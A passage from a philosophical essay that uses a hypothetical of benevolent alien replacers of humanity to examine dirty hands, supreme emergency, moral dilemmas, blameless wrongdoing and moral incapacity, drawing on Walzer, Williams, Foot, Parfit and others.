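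It is harder to say whether resisting wrongs the beings who miss out on the better outcome. In the better-lives version they never exist, so nobody can apologise to them or compensate them. In the harm version they do exist, and adults who knowingly go on ruining their lives wrong them whether or not anyone also fires on the replacers' ships.

A hermit who has harmed no one and sabotages a ship to save his own life only stops others from rescuing the victims. McMahan thinks the villagers may jam the bomb doors although 100 civilians will die, but this doesn't show that they do the civilians no wrong. Someone who snatches away a lifebelt that a stranger has thrown to a drowning man surely wrongs him, even if he does it to save himself from drowning. Even if the hermit was entitled to act, he may still owe the victims some help afterwards.

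A resistance movement would also wrong human beings. Walzer says people are right to be wary of politicians because politicians claim to serve others while ruling them and using violence against them. A movement that claimed to speak for humanity could do the same. Its officers might force unwilling people to fight, or keep quiet about a raid on a town to protect a source. The victims would include collaborators who had never asked anyone to defend them.

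Philosophers disagree about whether people share the guilt of a leader who acts for them. Dennis Thompson holds that in a democracy the leader acts with the citizens' consent and on their principles. According to the encyclopedia, however, being a citizen does not by itself implicate someone who thinks a leader should never have ordered torture. By that standard, humans who cheered when the commander tortured the cook would share the commander's guilt, but collaborators who had condemned her would not, even though she saved their lives too.

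### Supreme emergency

Walzer later argued that leaders may sometimes do much worse things than torture one prisoner. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he held that Britain was justified in deliberately bombing German civilians early in the Second World War, apparently until about the end of 1941, because it faced a supreme emergency, in which the danger was imminent and a Nazi victory would have been a catastrophe. He thought the bombing after that period was simply immoral. He came to believe that people may dirty their hands only in such an emergency, when a community faces something like death.

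This is the most promising argument for resisters who want to justify attacks on the innocent out of loyalty, because it starts from what leaders owe to their own communities. Walzer says that the purpose of political leaders is to protect the community, and that no government may put the community's life at risk while any action, even an immoral one, would reduce the danger. Benbaji's *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* reports an objection by Daniel Statman that makes the connection with loyalty clearer. Statman argues that the balance of good and evil can't explain the exemption. He says that when a community's existence is at stake and the choice is between "us" and "them", most people would justify choosing "us".

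Walzer gives communities this importance because their members share a way of life, which their ancestors developed and which they expect to pass on to their children. He thinks that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable". He says the only loss greater than that of one's community would be the destruction of humanity, which the resisters could claim they are trying to prevent.

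A person whose life is in danger may attack only the attacker, not bystanders. Walzer admits that he can't explain why communities should be allowed more without giving them "a kind of transcendence" that he doesn't believe they have.

The encyclopedia objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. Foreign occupiers may suppress a people's customs without massacring anyone, and occupied peoples have often adapted, so it is far from obvious that leaders may slaughter innocents to prevent such suppression. In the killing case, people would lose both their lives and their way of life, so it doesn't matter which Walzer meant. In the sterilising case, everyone lives to old age but nobody is left to inherit anything, so an appeal to the continuity of the community would seem to permit the resisters to bomb replacer cities to prevent a painless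 operation. It would also seem to permit the last forty speakers of a language to keep their valley dry even if a million people downstream drowned as a result.

The crowding-out case hardly looks like an emergency, since humanity would dwindle over generations. The replacers might even keep human languages and festivals going. Most people would not find this reassuring, although they would have little to complain about if the way of life is what matters.

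Nazism is also a poor model for benevolent replacers. British leaders could say that a German victory would be terrible for Britain and much of the rest of the world, so loyalty and impartial concern led them to the same conclusion. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's doctrine as one for nations fighting a just war and facing a morally disastrous defeat. Resisters in the better-lives version of the killing case can meet both conditions, because the replacers would wrongfully kill ten billion people. But if the replacers in the harm version are justified, the resisters' defeat would be a disaster for humans but not a moral disaster.

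Walzer adds that leaders in an emergency must not cause an even worse disaster. In the harm version, a human victory would ruin the lives of 300 billion beings, who presumably have peoples and ways of life of their own. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a society's enemies could use the supreme emergency argument too. If they could, humanity's victims might be entitled to bomb human cities. The resisters could avoid this conclusion only by claiming that human communities matter more than others. Williams would let them say that human communities matter more *to them*, but they could hardly expect the victims to accept this as a reason for dying.

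Attacks on the innocent would also have to work. Replacers far more powerful than humanity would be unlikely to give up because someone had bombed their schools, and since they are kind, they might respond better to an appeal. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, points out that leaders in an emergency can accept greater risks to civilians as a side effect of attacking military targets, without targeting the civilians themselves. Resisters could therefore bomb the factory that makes the gas even if families lived next door, and would seldom need to target the families.

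A small resistance group would find it harder to invoke supreme emergency than a government would. Walzer was reluctant to let people without a state use the doctrine at all. He later imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s to stop the mass murder of the Jews. He thought such attacks might have been excusable, but not justifiable, if they had been likely to succeed, which he doubted. His militants faced extermination by one of the worst regimes in history. If even they would have had only an excuse, resisters who bombed the homes of benevolent aliens could hardly claim a justification, and without one they would not have dirty hands.

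Brian Orend, another just-war theorist, agrees with Walzer that leaders who kill civilians to save their people in a supreme emergency do wrong, but denies that the emergency makes the killing right. Leaders who refuse also do wrong, because they fail to protect their own civilians, so no option is morally permissible. Orend thinks that people in this position will fight to survive whatever moralists tell them, and he offers rules for doing so sensibly. Under his rules, they should kill civilians only as a last resort, announce what they intend to do, appeal to other countries for help, aim only at survival and have a reasonable chance of success.

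Some of these supposed rules of prudence look more like moral rules. A government that wanted only to survive might do better to strike without warning, and to take even a slim chance if it had no other. Orend's appeal to instinct is also doubtful. A frightened person may lash out or run away by instinct, but ministers who plan a bombing campaign over several weeks are making a decision.

On his reading, resisters who killed innocents to save humanity would not have dirty hands, because they would not have done the right thing. Parkin (2014), a pacifist, reaches a similar view in *Pacifism, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Tragedy*, and adds that people forced into such a choice may deserve to be excused. The encyclopedia makes the same distinction between dirty hands and genuine dilemmas. In a case of dirty hands, one course of action is decisively the one to take, even if it is ugly.

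### Justified wrongs without dirty hands

Much resistance would wrong somebody, but not gravely enough to dirty anyone's hands. In the killing case, a family might steal a replacer's fuel to reach the caves, or saboteurs might wreck an unattended ship. If they were entitled to save their lives this way, they would be like Feinberg's backpacker. They should pay for the fuel and the ship if they ever can, but they need not be haunted by what they did. Walzer notes that Nozick thought a person who breaks a moral rule for good reason may be left with a duty to make reparations. Nozick didn't call this guilt, and "guilt" would be too strong a word for what the family should feel about stealing fuel.

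Killing is a harder case. Suppose a woman in McMahan's border village shoots down the five airmen to save her life. If Steinhoff is right that the airmen are liable, she does them no wrong. If McMahan's present view is right, she isn't permitted to shoot. She commits a justified wrong only on McMahan's earlier view. In that case Eggert would presumably say the woman has dirty hands, because Eggert's account includes serious wrongs that are merely permissible as well as those that necessity requires.

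But nobody could have reproached the woman for holding her fire, whereas people who knew about the bombs would have hoped that Walzer's politician would overcome his scruples, and could have reproached him if he hadn't. Walzer's agents also chose a life in which they might have to do terrible things, and he says we can learn nothing from his cases about people who fall into the dilemma, as she did when a plane appeared over her house. She should grieve for the airmen and do what she can for their families, but it seems too harsh to say that she must also think of herself as a criminal.

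A father who kills the crew of an armed replacer ship to save his children is closer to the politician. If Lazar is right about associative duties, the father may be required to kill them even though they are innocent and the outcome will be worse, and his neighbours might well despise him if he stood by. He could then have dirty hands out of loyalty. But his loyalty would be to his children, and a volunteer who helped him kill the crew for the sake of humanity could not appeal to that duty.

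## Whether resisting would be a tragedy or an excusable mistake

A father who kills an innocent crew to save his children has dirty hands only if killing the crew was the right thing to do. But perhaps nothing he could have done was right, which would make his choice tragic. Or perhaps he did wrong, but under such pressure that it would be unfair to blame him. Singer would presumably say that anyone who resists out of loyalty does wrong.

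### Three kinds of tragedy

An avalanche that kills a class of schoolchildren is tragic because the loss is so great, even though nobody did anything wrong. In this sense, the end of humanity would be a tragedy however good the replacers' reasons were. In the harm version, a human victory would also be a tragedy, because of what the victims would then suffer.

A choice can also be tragic because even the best option leaves a real moral claim unmet. Philosophers call what the person still owes or regrets afterwards a moral remainder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes the officer of a wrecked ship who has to beat at drowning people's hands with an oar to keep them out of an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many people as anyone could have, and uses no more force than he must. The memory torments him, and it would surely be wrong to tell him not to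 give it a second thought.

In a genuine dilemma, every option is wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* adds that the wrong must warrant blame or guilt, since otherwise it matters much less whether dilemmas exist. The officer was not in a dilemma if keeping people out of the boat was right.

Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" that choosing between two conflicting obligations leaves a moral remainder, because the obligation I fail to meet doesn't go away. Conflicting beliefs are different. If I believe both that my train leaves at six and that it leaves at seven, finding out the true time gets rid of the false belief. Williams thought one sign that the unmet obligation really did apply is agent-regret, the regret people feel at having done something themselves. A driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels something that a sorry passer-by doesn't.

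Foot accepted that two obligations, in one sense of the word, can conflict and both be real, but she compared them to clashing social engagements. Someone who has promised to attend two dinners on the same night owes one host an apology. It doesn't follow that going to the other dinner was wrong.

The hermit who sabotages a ship to save his own life would leave a moral remainder in this way. If he was entitled to do it, his choice was tragic, like the officer's, but he wasn't in a dilemma.

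### Agamemnon and Antigone

One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, the commander in Aeschylus's play who must sacrifice his daughter if the Greek fleet is to sail for Troy. Martha Nussbaum argues in *The Fragility of Goodness* that he could not avoid guilt. He didn't create the conflict, but he chooses freely between the two options, and at first he sees how terrible both are and grieves. On Nussbaum's reading, the chorus blames him mainly for throwing himself into the killing once he has decided, as if deciding had made it right. His men lift the girl over the altar like a goat. Other readers think the scene is more about how a man becomes corrupt than about an impossible choice.

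On either reading, people who do something terrible for a good reason can add to the wrong if they stop being troubled by it. A resister who had to sink a ship with settlers' children aboard would be at fault if she celebrated. So would a collaborator who came to think of the people he helped to sterilise as livestock. But we could not tell from their attitudes whether sinking the ship or helping the replacers was wrong.

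The conflict in Sophocles's *Antigone* is mainly between two people. Antigone buries her brother, who died attacking the city, although Creon, its ruler, has forbidden it. Hegel thought that both were defending something legitimate, she the family and he the state, and that each went wrong by recognising nothing else. The resisters and the replacers may seem to be in the same position.

A conflict between a replacer and a resister need not put either of them in a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a dilemma facing one person from an interpersonal conflict, in which each of two people ought to do something but they can't both succeed. If a justified replacer ought to release the gas and a mother ought to stop him, each can still do the right thing by trying, even though one of them will fail.

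Hegel noticed, however, that Antigone also lived under Creon's rule and that Creon was also a father, so each was bound by what the other was defending. Similarly, a resister who thinks the replacers' victims matter has responsibilities to both her children and the victims, and cannot meet both. *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies* describes dilemmas as incompatible responsibilities to two parties who each have a legitimate claim. This fits the harm version of replacement, but in the better-lives version it is hard to identify the second party.

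### Whether every option can be wrong

The best-known argument against dilemmas rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Suppose a justified replacer ship is about to kill a woman's children, and letting it through will save many other beings. Someone who believes that the woman faces a dilemma might accept all of the following.

1. She ought to stop the ship, and she ought to let it through.
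2. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both of them.
3. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
4. She can't do both.

These statements can't all be true. Opponents of dilemmas reject the first and say she has only one real duty. Fives (2024) explains that philosophers who reason like this must also deny that Agamemnon was obliged both to sacrifice his daughter and not to.

Williams gave up the second statement, which philosophers call the agglomeration principle. The principle is not obviously true. It may be sensible to accept a job in Leeds and sensible to accept one in Lima, but not sensible to accept both. Perhaps "ought" works the same way, although a person who ought to pay the rent and ought to pay the gas bill does seem to have a duty to pay both.

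The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers another argument stronger. The argument assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that whatever a required act makes unavoidable is also required. Letting the ship through means not stopping it, so if the mother is required to let it through, she is required not to stop it. If she is also required to stop it, the same act is both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second assumption, which does have some odd results. A traveller ought to help a man who has been robbed, and can't do so unless there was a robbery, but nobody concludes that there ought to have been a robbery. But the robbery has already happened, so the example gives little reason to doubt that if the mother must let the ship through, she must also refrain from stopping it.

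Ruth Barcan Marcus, in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency", argued that dilemmas would not make morality contradictory. She called a set of rules consistent if people could obey them all in every circumstance in some possible world. In a world that the replacers never reached, people could always protect their children and never obstruct the rescue of innocent victims. This is little comfort to people in the world the replacers did reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such people to a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also be candid with the court when the client lies under oath. Knowing that both duties would be easy to meet if clients never lied doesn't help her.

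According to Greenspan, Marcus would add a rule that people should try to avoid getting into such conflicts. Soldiers who expected the replacers could follow it by refusing to swear an oath to defend humanity whatever the cost to others. If they swore it anyway, they would be partly responsible for their trouble, like a man who makes two promises knowing he can't keep both.

Greenspan also doubts that guilt is always unavoidable in these cases. If a doctor can save only one of two equally urgent patients, it seems implausible that he is guilty whichever he treats. Those who deny that there are real moral dilemmas say that his duty is to save one *or* the other. They say the same about Sophie, who had to choose which of her children would die. Fewer people find this answer satisfying in her case, because both of her options seem forbidden, rather than just leaving something undone.

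Most resisters don't face even the doctor's difficulty, since loyalty to the species seems to allow them to fight but not require it. Parents and sworn defenders are the most likely exceptions. Tessman thinks that some moral requirements are non-negotiable: breaking them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If protecting one's child and not killing the innocent are both requirements of this kind, a father who can save his children only by killing an innocent crew does wrong whatever he does.

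Tessman may be right, but the premise is very strong. The philosopher Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions. On this view, a father's duty might be to protect his children by every means short of killing innocent people. Most people already understand parental duties in roughly this way. They don't think a father whose son needs a heart transplant fails him by refusing to murder a donor. They will find it harder to say this about a father whose children are in danger from the crew themselves.

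### What grief can show

Those who believe moral dilemmas exist also appeal to remorse. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had nobody else. Whichever he chose, he would feel remorse, and it seems he should. If remorse is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he would have done wrong either way.

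In *Moral Dilemmas Revisited*, Foot (2002) replied, much as Nielsen did about dirty hands, that feeling guilty doesn't prove guilt. She also denied that anyone is ever forced to choose between wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will bitterly regret the pain she caused, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Remorse differs from regret in including the belief that one has done wrong, not in being more painful. So anyone who says the student ought to feel *remorse* is already assuming that he did wrong.

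Lane (2025) notes that some philosophers have taken justified distress at a right act as evidence that wrongdoing was unavoidable. Foot's reply avoids that conclusion if regret or grief is enough to explain why the distress is justified.

A resister's regret doesn't show that the replacers had a claim on her. Suppose humanity wins in the better-lives version, and she regrets that a hundred billion happy children will never be born. A couple who decide not to have a family may also be sad about the children they might have had, but they haven't wronged those children. In the harm version, the victims do have a claim, but only because humans are ruining their lives, so a resister owes them just as much if she feels no regret.

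The same is true of a collaborator who weeps when the last school closes. A son who agrees to let doctors switch off his dying father's ventilator may grieve for years, and nobody infers that he wronged his father. If the replacers sterilised people against their will, they and the collaborator infringed those people's rights, whether or not the collaborator grieved. But if humanity dwindled because others used resources that no living human owned, the collaborator's grief may be only a response to a great loss.

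Feelings are better evidence about the people who have them than about whether those people acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy when the boy's sledge slides under his car. Bill is not at fault, but we would find it chilling if he calmly said that he had nothing to apologise for. A resister who felt nothing about the replacers' victims would seem callous in the same way, even if all her acts had been permissible.

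### Wrong acts from good motives

Even if resistance is a moral error, the resister might deserve no blame, because the loyalty that led her to resist may be a good thing for people to have. Parfit (1984) developed this idea for consequentialists in *Reasons and Persons* and called it blameless wrongdoing.

His example is Clare, a consequentialist who could either benefit her child or give a stranger a much greater benefit. She loves her child, so she benefits him, and she believes this is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. But she also believes it would be wrong to rid herself of this love, since on the whole the world goes better when parents love their children. She concludes that her act was immoral but that she is not, and that she should feel no remorse.

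Parfit then imagines that Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die. This case is harder, because the outcome might have been better on the whole if she had never loved him. Clare can answer that she had no reason to expect her love to have such a bad effect. She also could not have stopped loving him in time to save the strangers, because people can't stop loving someone whenever other lives are at stake.

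A resister could say much the same. The loyalty that makes people send rescuers into a burning building has presumably done a great deal of good, and nobody had reason to expect benevolent aliens. But the excuse depends on how much time she had. If the aliens release gas the day after they arrive, she can't be expected to have changed her deepest attachments. The excuse is weaker in the crowding-out case, where humanity dwindles over generations, because people would have decades to reconsider their loyalty or teach their children a milder one. It would also fail for anyone who fought the replacers out of a general hatred of foreigners.

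Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even when it comes from a motive the person ought to have. He imagines that an enemy will kill his children unless he lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The enemy later threatens to ruin his career with the film unless he helps with minor crimes. If Parfit gives up his career to escape the blackmail, the children will die, but if he refuses to help, the enemy will only ruin his career. He therefore ought to make himself open to blackmail and remain so, but he acts wrongly each time he helps with a crime to save his career. Loyalty to humanity could likewise be worth having and still lead to wrong acts.

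*Against Blameless Wrongdoing* (2002) argues that consequentialists should count an act's motives and side effects as part of the act. Clare's gift to her child might then be right, since the love it expresses would count in its favour. This would not justify the resister in the harm version, because whatever good her loyalty does on other days is unlikely to outweigh 300 billion ruined lives.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, raises a more damaging objection. Everyone accepts that a good motive can reduce the blame for a wrong act. But if someone is fully responsible for an act and ought not to be blamed or feel remorse at all, it is unclear what calling the act morally wrong could mean. A consequentialist might answer that it means only that another act would have had better results. Adams objects that this makes the consequentialist account of wrongness true by definition,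 and that failing to do what is best differs importantly from doing wrong.

The objection is especially awkward for a critic of the resisters. If the critic says that a resister acted wrongly but deserves no blame, should feel no remorse and needn't try to be different, the critic seems to be claiming only that the resister made the outcome worse, which the resisters granted at the start. To accuse them of an error, the critic must add something, for example that people should have stopped them or that their friends should have advised them not to fight.

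### "I can't"

Some resisters would say that they could not have done anything else, rather than that they had a good motive. In *Moral Incapacity* (1995), Williams discusses what people mean when they say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of an act. He adds that such an incapacity can also be a failing, such as feebleness.

Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), explains how a moral incapacity differs from an ordinary psychological block. Someone who tried to eat the brain of a live monkey would probably fail because of a psychological block, whereas someone with a moral incapacity doesn't try. Her "I can't" is the conclusion of deliberation that she went through or could have gone through, and she may learn something about herself by reaching it. A clerk might work through the replacers' case for an hour, find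 no mistake in it, and still discover that she can't give them the list of her neighbours.

Williams thought that the clerk's moral incapacity doesn't excuse her, even though people usually aren't to blame for what they couldn't help. A moral incapacity expresses a person's character, and he thought that expressing one's character is perhaps the most substantial way an action can be one's own. The clerk therefore isn't like Dudley, the grocer who gave in to the mobsters' threats. She is responsible for refusing if it was wrong and deserves credit if it was right.

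The clerk's "I can't" doesn't show that she was right, either. Altshuler imagines a man in charge of an orphanage who can't refuse the person he loves anything, even when this means embezzling the orphans' money. A year later, he thinks his beloved is too demanding and the orphans need every penny. If his earlier inability to refuse outweighed his duty to the orphans, then any obsession would outweigh such a duty while it lasted. Williams is surely right that morality shouldn't ignore what people find unthinkable, but anyone who would suffer because of the clerk's refusal is entitled to a better reason than her inability to consider the alternative.

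### Why an excuse is no help in deciding

Suppose a member of the resistance asks a friend whether she should blow up a ship. If he replies that it would be wrong but that nobody could blame her, he has given her a reason not to do it. An excuse affects how we should judge someone who has done wrong, so it can't count in favour of doing it. Someone who goes ahead because she expects to be excused usually loses the excuse. For example, a man who gets drunk so that he can blame the drink for what he says to his brother deserves more blame than one who merely drank too much.

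Clare acted out of love for her child. If she had acted because she knew she would be blameless, her motive would have been much less worth having. A resister must likewise decide on the basis of her loyalty, the danger to her children and what the victims stand to lose, and leave her friends to decide later whether to forgive her.

Telling her that she faces a genuine dilemma would not help much either, because she would learn only that both options were wrong. It is more useful for her to know that her choice will leave a moral remainder. She can then look for the option that leaves the smallest one and start thinking about how she would make amends.

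### Tests for telling the verdicts apart

One way to test whether the resister did wrong is to ask what they would owe afterwards. This test can mislead, because people can owe something without having done wrong. For example, a coach who rightly leaves a girl out of the team still owes her encouragement.

We can also ask whether other people may stop the resister. An excuse would not protect her from being stopped. A policeman may ram the car of a driver who has a seizure and is heading for a crowd, even though the driver is blameless. But McMahan thinks a neutral stranger might also be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming the bomb doors, although the villagers are within their rights. So we learn more by asking about people who have the same stake as the resister. If even they ought to stop her, she has no special permission to act.

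The most useful test is to ask what an honest friend who knew all the facts should advise, because nobody can sincerely advise an act while thinking it wrong on the whole. The table shows the advice we would expect under each verdict.

| Verdict | What the person owes afterwards | Whether people with the same stake should stop them | An honest friend's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible, wrongs nobody | Nothing, or ordinary kindness | No | "You may" |
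| Justified wrong | An apology or compensation | No | "You may, but make amends" |
| Dirty hands | The same, with guilt and perhaps a penalty | No | "Do it, and answer for it" |
| Tragic dilemma | Something serious, whatever they choose | Unclear, since stopping them forces them into another wrong | "Neither choice is right" |
| Excusable error | An apology or compensation, with little or no blame | Yes | "Don't" |

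### A resister and a collaborator

Joan and Martin work at the waterworks of a town of a thousand people. In the harm version of the sterilising case, replacers have installed a machine that will add their drug to the water supply tomorrow. Suppose that the replacers are justified and that no gentler method would work. Joan wants children and has never harmed anyone. Tonight she smashes the machine, which hurts nobody in the town. In the invented figures, sterilising one person prevents the loss of 30 lives, so if the replacers can't replace the machine, her act will lead to the loss of 30,000 lives.

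Joan owes the victims whatever help she can give them, and perhaps owes the replacers for the machine. So their claims were real, but that doesn't settle whether she did wrong. Nor does the fact that a neutral visitor might be entitled to lock her out of the building. Suppose Joan had told her sister, who also wants children and drinks the water, what she planned to do. If the sister should have hidden the hammer, Joan was not permitted to use it.

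Steinhoff holds that people needn't give up their bodily integrity for strangers, so the sister could probably have told Joan to go ahead. Joan would then have done at most a justified wrong. Someone who counts only what each side stands to lose would have told her not to, since the victims lose 300 times as much. On that view Joan made a very understandable mistake, and the sister might soon forgive her. Joan didn't face a dilemma on either view, because nobody had a right to demand that she smash the machine, so leaving it alone would not have been wrong. She did promise to keep the water safe when she took the job, but such a promise is probably overridden when 30,000 lives depend on breaking it.

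The next morning, Martin repairs the machine and switches it on for the victims' sake, although he is fond of his neighbours and had hoped to be a godfather. He may well have dirty hands. If the replacers are justified, a neutral adviser could tell him to do it, but his neighbours have kept their rights over their own bodies, so he has wronged them even if he was right. They are still alive, and he owes them an explanation, an apology and as much help as he can give when they grow old without children. They were also entitled to stand in the doorway, just as the villagers may jam the bomb doors.

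Now suppose that in the better-lives version Martin switched on the machine to make room for happier beings. Nobody needed rescuing, so neither he nor the replacers had a lesser-evil justification. A neutral visitor should have stopped him, and an honest friend should have told him to leave the machine broken. Martin would then be the one who needed an excuse. He could offer one like Clare's, that concern for the good of others is a motive nobody should want him to lose, but his neighbours could fairly ask why he had not been concerned about them too.
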